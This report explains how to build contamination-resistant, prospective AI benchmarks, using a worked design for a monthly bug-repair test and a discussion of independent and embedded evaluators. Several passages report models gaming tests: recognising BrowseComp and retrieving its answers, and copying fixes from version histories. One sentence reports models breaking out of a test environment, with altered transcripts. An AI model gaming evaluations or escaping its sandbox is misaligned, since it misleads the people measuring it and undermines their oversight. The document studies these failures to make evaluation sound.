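Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. It also describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A model that gave the same wrong answer as the old answer key had probably been exposed to the key, unless the mistake was an easy one to make.

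Testers can prevent most of this leakage by writing the items after the developer has frozen the model. If they need a developer's money before then, they can withhold the solutions to a larger share of the problems, put the ban on other uses in writing, and publish a record of who received each item and when.

### Items that testers send to the developer

Testing a commercial model can reveal the questions to its developer, even if the solutions stay secret. To test GPT-5.2 Pro on the 20 held-out Tier 4 problems, Epoch had to send them to OpenAI's servers. First Proof faced the same difficulty in trying its research problems on commercial models.

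A private benchmark can leak into training data when someone runs it. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 partly on data from users who had opted in, so a tester who uses an opted-in account may be supplying the questions along with the model's answers, some of which will be correct. Stored conversations don't automatically become training data, and an outsider would find it hard to prove that they had.

A company may log the test items sent to its model and train its next model on them. Logging cannot inflate the score of the model being tested, because its training is already over, but it could inflate the next model's score. A tester can therefore run all the models of interest at about the same time and then treat the items as exposed. If the items have to last longer, the tester needs a contract that forbids the company from storing or training on them, or has to test only open-weight models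 on the tester's own computers.

### Answers found while the test is running

Even brand-new items offer no protection if the model can look up the answers. This is a particular problem for BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions that models answer by searching the web, because a tester can't disconnect the model from the internet.

In March 2026, Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp results for Opus 4.6 after improving its program for detecting cheating. In one configuration, where a main agent assigns work to several others, the program flagged 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. According to Anthropic, the model solved two of these by recognizing the benchmark and recovering its answers. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and ran the 11 problems again. The model still solved 8 of them, so the score fell only from 86.8% to 86.6%.

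The rerun gives a direct estimate of inflation. If Anthropic had counted all 11 answers as wrong, it would have deducted 0.9 points instead of 0.2. The number of flagged problems is probably a minimum, though, because Anthropic's earlier program had missed cases on this test and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions.

Testers can instead replace the live web with a fixed collection of documents. BrowseComp-Plus, a variant of BrowseComp that Anthropic used for Opus 4.5, has about 100,000 documents that people have checked. This makes the test less realistic, but the tester knows what the model could have found. Web access isn't always a leak. Epoch allows it on FrontierMath because the problems are not public and looking up mathematical papers is a legitimate part of solving them.

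The test environment can also contain the answers. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. Angulo and colleagues cite research in which scores fell once testers blocked access to later changes in such histories. They advise removing files that contain answers, isolating the environment and reading the transcript of each run. They don't consider it a safeguard to tell the model not to look for answers, because that works only if the model obeys.

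Transcripts can also be unreliable. When models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, an independent investigation found that the transcripts had been altered. Angulo and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the environment's boundary separately. In their review, only one of the 21 documents that described a system with some route to outside information fully reported how the testers had controlled that route.

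These controls apply to a single run. A benchmark's creator can't guarantee that its answers will stay hidden, because that depends on which model takes the test and what that model can access.

### What no date removes

A model can do well on new items because it has practiced on very similar ones. ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which a model has to infer a rule from a few examples, has public puzzles and a private test set. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 on the public puzzles, and the model scored 94% on the private ones. It scored 69% on ARC-AGI-2, for which it had no specific training. The difference does not measure the effect of practice, because ARC-AGI-2 was designed to be harder and practice on ARC-AGI-1 may have helped with it. But the 94% does not show how well the model reasons about unfamiliar problems, because it had trained on the same kind of puzzle.

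New mathematics contests have the same limitation. Balunovic and colleagues found that AIME, HMMT and a third contest ranked the models similarly, with correlations above 0.8, and took this as a sign that results from one contest generalize to similar contests. Correlations would also be this high if some developers had prepared their models more thoroughly than others for short-answer contest problems.

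Altering the items helps only partly. Balunovic and colleagues argue that altered problems still require the same pattern of reasoning, so a model can keep much of its advantage. A contest with an unfamiliar format would be a harder test only until developers started preparing for it.

### How much a strict prospective test would help

The table ranks the failures by how much a strict prospective test would reduce each one, starting with the greatest reduction.

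| Failure | Reduction | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Vague or incomplete cutoffs | Complete | Nothing, if the freeze is real |
| Early access to the items | Nearly complete | Knowledge of the authors' earlier problems |
| Logged prompts | Complete for the first use | Exposure of later models if the tester reuses the items |
| Unannounced updates to hosted models | Large | Reliance on the developer's word, unless the tester stores the model |
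| Answers found during the test | Large if the model answers before anyone publishes a solution | Answers left in the test environment |
| Recycled problems | Small | Versions that circulated before the freeze |
| Old code and other old sources | Small | Nearly everything the model learned about them |
| Familiar templates and formats | None | The whole advantage |

The first four rows depend on whether outsiders can verify the freeze. A published hash lets them do this only for open-weight models. For a hosted model, the best evidence is usually a dated version name, and an unannounced change would again allow most of the leaks that the freeze was supposed to prevent.

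## How would one build such an evaluation, step by step?

To get the protection of a prospective test, a tester has to settle nearly everything before producing the first score. Software repair is a good example because new bugs appear every day, code-hosting sites record when people report them, and a program can check whether a fix works. Suppose a testing center runs such a test continuously, adding a batch of new bugs every month. Most of the steps have working precedents, but the parts marked as proposals are untested.

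| Step | What the tester does | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the capability | States the task, the kind of software and the limits on time and tools | Established |
| 2. Choose a dated source | Takes newly reported bugs from 30 open-source projects and changes the projects every month | Dated sources are established; changing the projects is a proposal |
| 3. Register the rules | Publishes the plan, including which bugs count for which model | Established in medicine; the safety margin around cutoffs is a proposal |
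| 4. Freeze the models | Stores open-weight models and records dated versions of hosted ones | Established; having an outsider hash a hosted model's weights is a proposal |
| 5. Collect and check items | Tests each grader and has engineers review doubtful bugs | Established |
| 6. Run once | Runs all models in the same week without internet access | Established |
| 7. Score | Compares models bug by bug and allows for related bugs | Established |
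| 8. Publish | Reports the scores, the faults found and the smallest leak the test could have detected | Established in parts; the full checklist is a proposal |
| 9. Retire the items | Releases the batch and stops counting it for later models | Established |

### The task and the source

The model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix. It passes if it fixes the bug without breaking anything that worked before. A high score is good evidence that the model can repair reported bugs in public code, but much weaker evidence that it can design new software.

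The definition should also specify the mix of projects. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) took the results of 134 systems on the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified and reweighted them to match a chosen mix. The largest change in a system's score was 12.0 points. In the monthly test, every project counts equally because the tester draws 30 projects at random from a long list and takes five bugs from each. The total of 150 bugs is ambitious, at nearly three times SWE-rebench's batch for February 2026.

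The tester needs a human fix for each bug to build and check the grader. Bugs that people report and fix within days are probably easier than most, so the tester waits up to 30 days for a fix and groups bugs by the month in which they first appeared. Each batch is therefore ready about a month after that month ends.

### Which bugs count for which model

Let aᵢ be the date of the first public trace of bug i, which may be the report, a forum complaint or a draft fix. Let cⱼ be the last day of the period that the developer of model j gives as its training cutoff, so that "January 2026" becomes January 31. Let m be a safety margin, and let fⱼ be the date from which the model has stayed fixed. That is the release date of a dated version, or the day the tester stored the weights if that came first. Bug i counts toward model j's score if

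aᵢ > min(cⱼ + m, fⱼ).

A margin of 90 days after the stated cutoff covers most of the "few months" by which a model's knowledge can run past it. The margin ends sooner if the model is released within those 90 days, because a fixed model can't learn anything after its release. If the tester has no reliable cutoff, the tester uses only the release date to decide which material is new enough.

The table applies the rule to three real models and four invented bugs. Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, and has a cutoff of January 2026, so its threshold is May 1, 90 days after January 31. Fable 5.1 has a cutoff of June 2026, so its 90-day margin would run to September 28, but the model came out on September 1. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on December 1, 2025, and in this example the tester has no reliable cutoff for it.

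| Bug | First public trace | DeepSeek-V3.2 (after December 1, 2025) | Fable 5 (after May 1, 2026) | Fable 5.1 (after September 1, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fixed in March 2026 | November 20, 2025 | No | No | No |
| B | April 12, 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| C | July 20, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| D | October 5, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Bug B postdates Fable 5's stated cutoff but falls within the margin. A tester who compares all three models can use only bug D. If the tester had registered the rules by the end of September, the test on bug D would also be prospective for all three.

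Researchers who test software repair already use simpler rules. *BRIEF* (2026), which presents a repair method, tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on 41 Java bugs created after the model's release. It excluded the newer GPT-6-Luna from this check because no benchmark yet contained Java bugs created after that model's release. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026) compares the date of each fix with each model's documented cutoff and reports results separately for fixes before and after the cutoff. A rule based on the fix date would have admitted bug A for DeepSeek-V3.2.

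For Fable 5, the margin excludes three months of material, or about 450 bugs. The tester can publish a second score with m = 0 to show how much the margin affects the result, though recency could also explain a difference between the two scores.

### Rules and hardware

The registration for a test of programming agents must also specify the computer they run on. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, one Claude model took Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processor limits, with everything else unchanged. Its score was 6 points higher without limits than under strict ones, which is more than the 5-point difference between models that the monthly test is meant to detect.

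Part of the effect came from crashes. Under strict limits, 5.8% of runs failed for technical reasons, compared with 0.5% without limits. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra memory mostly prevented crashes, and changes in the score were within the noise. Beyond that, the model began to solve tasks with memory-intensive methods, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends specifying both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system stops the program. It also recommends doubting leads of less than 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.

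The rules also have to say when the tester may repeat a run. *ClawProBench* (2026), a test of workplace agents, proposes allowing a repeat only when the provider or the test software fails. A developer who tunes a system after seeing a low score has to submit it under a new label that marks it as exposed. The release should include hashes of all files and a log of every repair made after the freeze.

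The tester then freezes the models and adds two stored open-weight models that take every batch. These serve as anchors for linking results across months and as controls for later checks. Such controls are hard to add afterwards. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, describes a plan to check ten benchmarks for contamination by comparing models from before and after each benchmark's release, but seven of the benchmarks had no usable group of earlier models.

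### Checking the bugs

Careful review before release does not catch every fault. People and language models had reviewed Terminal-Bench 2.0 extensively, and testers had tried to cheat on it, but Buchanan and Zhou (*Benchmarks as Software*, 2026) still found problems in roughly 30% of its tasks. Their repairs raised accuracy by more than 10 points and moved some systems by up to three ranks, although the overall order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958).

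The tester first runs each grader several times on the faulty code and on the human fix. The grader has to reject the faulty code and accept the fix every time. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* also checks that the grader rejects incomplete repairs and detects damage to other functions. These checks can't show whether the grader would reject a correct repair that the grader's author hadn't thought of.

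To check that the tasks are sound, people have to solve some of them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that two AI audits flagged 200 of the old benchmark's 731 tasks. Then 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the flags, and they validated each repair by having someone implement the task again without seeing the original solution. The new version keeps 642 tasks. At the same rates, a tester who wants 150 sound bugs a month has to start with about 171. The audits would flag about 47 of those, and the engineers would need about 95 hours. A small center could manage that, but new bugs might need more work because SWE-Bench Pro had already been through one round of review.

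Some faults will surface only after the scores are published, and fixing them can change the ranking. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined an announced correction to the grading code of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Regrading stored answers reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 systems and moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Another release changed the criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks with no warning that old and new scores were no longer comparable. The tester should give the grader a version number and regrade every stored answer after a correction.

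### One run, scored bug by bug

The tester runs all models on the batch in the same week, with the same agent program, on computers that can connect only to the model. The tester also removes everything later than the bug report from the project's version history. Cursor, which sells a programming tool and trains its own models for it, tested models on the original SWE-Bench Pro with and without similar precautions. Without them, according to Cursor's auditing program, Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the published fix in 63% of its successful runs. When Cursor sealed the version history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

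Opus 4.8 looked up the fix for about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%) but lost only 14 points when it could no longer do so. This suggests that it could have solved most of those tasks anyway, and that exposure to a fix doesn't always inflate the score. Even the 14 points may be partly due to the loss of legitimate help, such as online documentation.

"Run once" refers to the registered run, which can include several attempts at each bug. In *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of whether coding agents follow instructions, an agent's accuracy on a single item varied by an average of 15.6 points over three rounds, while the best and worst agents were only 13.7 points apart overall. This comparison overstates the problem, because most of the noise on single items averages out over a whole test. Scoring each bug by the average of three attempts would still remove much of the luck. With ten models, that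 makes 4,500 runs a month, which would cost $22,500 at an assumed price of $5 each.

The main result is the difference in performance between two models on the same bugs. Jarmak also recommends analyzing this difference item by item. The tester calculates the margin of error by resampling whole projects.

### How many bugs the test needs

In seismology, Schorlemmer and colleagues write that their testing centers still have to address how long a forecasting test must run to have sufficient statistical power. The calculation is simple for two AI models that take the same pass-or-fail items.

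Let D be the share of bugs that only one of the two models solves, and let d be the true difference between their pass rates. On a single bug, the difference in results is 1, 0 or −1, with mean d and variance D − d². To detect the difference with 80% probability at the 5% significance level, the tester needs

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (D − d²) / d²

bugs. The number 1.960 comes from the significance level and 0.842 from the 80%. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses the same approximation without the small term d². For a difference of 5 points and D = 30%, the formula gives

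7.85 × (0.30 − 0.0025) / 0.0025 ≈ 930.

This result assumes that the bugs are independent. If each project supplies five bugs, and the differences between the models on those bugs have a correlation of 0.2, the tester needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many bugs, or about 1,680. At 150 bugs a month, the test takes just over 6 months if the bugs are independent and just over 11 if they are correlated.

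| True difference between the models | Independent bugs | Five related bugs per project | Months at 150 bugs a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 230 | 410 | 1.5 or 2.7 |
| 5 points | 930 | 1,680 | 6.2 or 11.2 |
| 3 points | 2,610 | 4,700 | 17 or 31 |

Changing the projects every month is important because it lets the effective number of independent bugs keep growing. If the same 30 projects supplied all the bugs and the correlation stayed at 0.2, each month's bugs would only enlarge the existing clusters, and the effective number could never exceed 30/0.2 = 150, however long the test ran.

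The correlation is a guess until someone measures it. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran 36 programming tasks 13 times each. Its original calculation determined how many pairs of results the experiment needed, but not how many tasks. The multiplier was between 2.4 and 12.4, depending on the model and the measure, so 13 repetitions were worth between one and about five independent tasks. For one model, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of 34.9 points or more, and could neither establish nor rule out an apparent gain of 27.6 points.

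D is also an assumption, and similar systems disagree less often. In *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with 322 test items, the five best systems disagreed on only 3.6% of items on average. If two successive versions of a model disagree on 10% of the bugs, the tester needs about 310 independent bugs to detect a 5-point difference, or 550 if the bugs are clustered. After the first batch, the tester can measure D without looking at which model is ahead and revise the target, as long as the registration allowed for this in advance.

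### When new models arrive faster than bugs

Eleven months is too long to wait when Fable 5.1 came out twelve weeks after Fable 5. In twelve weeks, the test would collect about 410 bugs, enough to detect a 10-point difference. The tester can pool bugs from several months, accept a less precise answer or find more material.

| Design | Months to reach the target | Projects needed |
|---|---|---|
| 150 bugs a month, five per project, 5-point target | 11.2 | 340 |
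| 150 a month, two per project, 5-point target | 7.5 | 560 |
| 300 a month, five per project, 5-point target | 5.6 | 340 |
| 300 a month, two per project, 5-point target | 3.7 | 560 |
| 150 a month, five per project, 10-point target | 2.7 | 80 |

All the designs in the table pool batches from several months. Pooling requires no extra resources, and changes in difficulty don't distort the comparison as long as both models are tested on every batch. If they are tested on different batches, their scores must be linked, which adds error. But pooling delays the result, and one of the models may be obsolete by then.

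The tester can publish the pooled difference every month, starting with a wide interval that shrinks over time. With five bugs per project, the 95% interval for the difference is about 12 points either way after one month, 7 after three and 3.5 after eleven. Readers then have to accept that most neighbors in a ranking are tied, as is also true of established benchmarks. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* found that most orderings within the top ten of SWE-bench Verified are statistically unresolved, even with 500 tasks.

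Extra money is best spent on adding projects, because taking two bugs from each project cuts the waiting time by a third without requiring more bugs. But someone has to get each new project's software and tests running, and a longer list will include projects with poorer tests. A reasonable plan is to publish pooled results monthly and spend any remaining money on new projects.

### What the report should contain

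The example entries describe an invented comparison of model X with a stored reference model, based on three monthly batches with 450 bugs in total.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Score with interval | X solved 61% (95% interval 55 to 67%) |
| Reference model on the same bugs | 54%; X leads by 7 points (0.2 to 13.8) |
| Results per batch | Lead of 9, 3 and 9 points |
| Setup | Model version, agent program, memory limits, three attempts per bug |
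| Item-quality audit | Engineers rechecked 60 random bugs and found 3 faulty (5%, interval 1 to 14%) |
| Exclusions | 6 faulty bugs removed before scoring; 11 timeouts counted as failures |
| Departures from the plan | One grader corrected after scoring; the lead was 7.2 points before the correction |
| Contamination check | X's lead was 2 points larger on the older half of the bugs; the check could reliably detect a change of 19 points |
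| Money and control | Who paid, who approved the text, and what the developer removed |

The contamination check is a difference-in-differences test that compares the tested model's lead over the clean reference model on the older and newer halves of the bugs. Each half has 225 bugs, so the lead has a standard error of 4.9 points in each, and the difference between the halves has a standard error of 6.9 points. The check can reliably detect a leak only if it changes the lead by about 2.8 times that, or 19 points. Passing it therefore doesn't prove that the test was clean, and readers have to base their confidence mainly on the dates, the freeze and the sealed computers.

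After publication, the tester releases the bugs, graders and stored answers. Later models with later cutoffs will have thresholds that fall after those bugs appeared, so the eligibility rule will automatically exclude the batch from their tests.

### Who could run it

A developer, an independent testing center or a public body could run the test, and each has a different weakness.

| | Developer | Independent center | Public body |
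|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Complete, including unreleased models | Whatever the developer agrees to | By agreement, or by law where one exists |
| Money | The developer's own budget | Fees, donations or a shared fund | Taxes |
| Conflict of interest | Gains from a good score | May need the developer's money or goodwill | Political pressure, national industry |
| Confidentiality | Sees every bug before training its next model | Has to protect both the bugs and the model | The same, along with duties to inform the public |

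In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators into their companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) defines this arrangement as employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. The evaluators mostly study alignment (whether models do what their developers intend), safeguards and the pace of research. Still, a testing center could use their contracts to gauge what terms to expect.

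**Access.** Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun receiving employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors.

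OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, for staff whom OpenAI must approve, and says this is not comparable to employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) both note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people for four months.

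Such periods are short for a prospective test. In six weeks, the repair test would collect about 200 bugs, enough to reliably detect only differences of 14 points or more. But a prospective test needs much less access than an alignment assessment. The tester has to be able to send requests to one unchanged model for as long as the test runs, and to publish the result.

**Cost and conflicts of interest.** Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture to evaluate Anthropic. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers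 pooled or government funding better. The repair test would cost a tiny fraction of those sums, so several developers could easily finance it through a shared fund that none of them controls.

Evaluators can have ties to developers besides money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, partly because METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Fixed rules and automatic grading give a repair test some protection from evaluators' favoritism, but not from a developer that ends access after a month of poor results. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) similarly argues that evaluation across the field depends on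 the goodwill of a few companies, which also demand very fast results.

A public body is less exposed to this pressure, but public involvement doesn't guarantee independence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) asks who chooses the tasks and the scoring, who controls the computers and model access, and whether participants can publish, repeat and continue the work. In one international exercise on AI agents, Kenya contributed new tasks on fraud and phishing but did not lead any part of the work or decide how to score it.

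**Confidentiality.** OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove non-public information from its report, and Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A repair score for such a model would therefore stay secret until OpenAI released the model. Transluce will report which access it requested and what OpenAI declined, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Apollo Research's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, do not let OpenAI remove a finding just because it is unfavorable.

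Redactions can still remove most of the key evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. When a UK House of Commons committee asked for the full report, White (2026) declined for Anthropic on December 4 in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

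A capability test can avoid much of this conflict, because pass rates on public bugs reveal little about how a company trains its models. The contract should allow the developer to redact details of the model, but not a score, an interval or the fact that a registered run took place.

It is probably best to split the work between an independent center, which would own the bugs, the rules and the archive, and evaluators embedded in the company, who could do what outsiders cannot. The embedded evaluators could hash a hosted model's weights at the freeze, confirm at every batch that the company's servers still run the same file, and check that the center's requests have not entered a training set. These checks are technically simple, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that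 companies have put in place.

### When a safety decision cannot wait

A company may have to decide within weeks whether a model needs stronger safeguards. It should write down beforehand which result triggers which action, and base the decision on the end of the interval that implies greater danger. Suppose the rule requires safeguards once a model can solve 70% of a test of hazardous skills, and the test has the same size and clustering as the repair test. After one month, the model has solved 62%, with an interval of 52 to 72%. Because the upper end is above 70%, the company adds the safeguards. If the score is still 62% after three months, the interval is 56 to 68%, and the company can reconsider.

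Old benchmarks also help here, because contamination rarely lowers a score. A model that fails a leaked test of dangerous skills probably lacks those skills, provided that it tried and the test was sound. A high score may be inflated, but the company should act on it until fresh items show otherwise. On tests of safe behavior, contamination can make a model look safer than it is, so a good result on old items does not justify removing a safeguard, though a bad result is still evidence of a problem.

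The center can also keep an emergency reserve of private bugs that it has never sent to any developer. With 400 bugs in reserve, the center could detect a 10-point difference immediately, but it could use the reserve only once per developer, and each refill would take months.

A center could also gain time by starting earlier. OpenAI says it has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4. A center could freeze such a version months before release, collect bugs while training continues, and then run both the early version and the final model on them. The bugs would be prospective for the early version. They would count for the final model only if they met the eligibility rule, so a large gain over the early version on newly public bugs would need further checking. Starting early also matters because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally,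 long before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

More access and data will not always settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low. But METR, which had seen the private version of the report and much other internal data, thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A decision rule should therefore also specify what happens when informed people disagree. The cautious default is to keep the safeguards and set a date by which the next batches of items will be ready.
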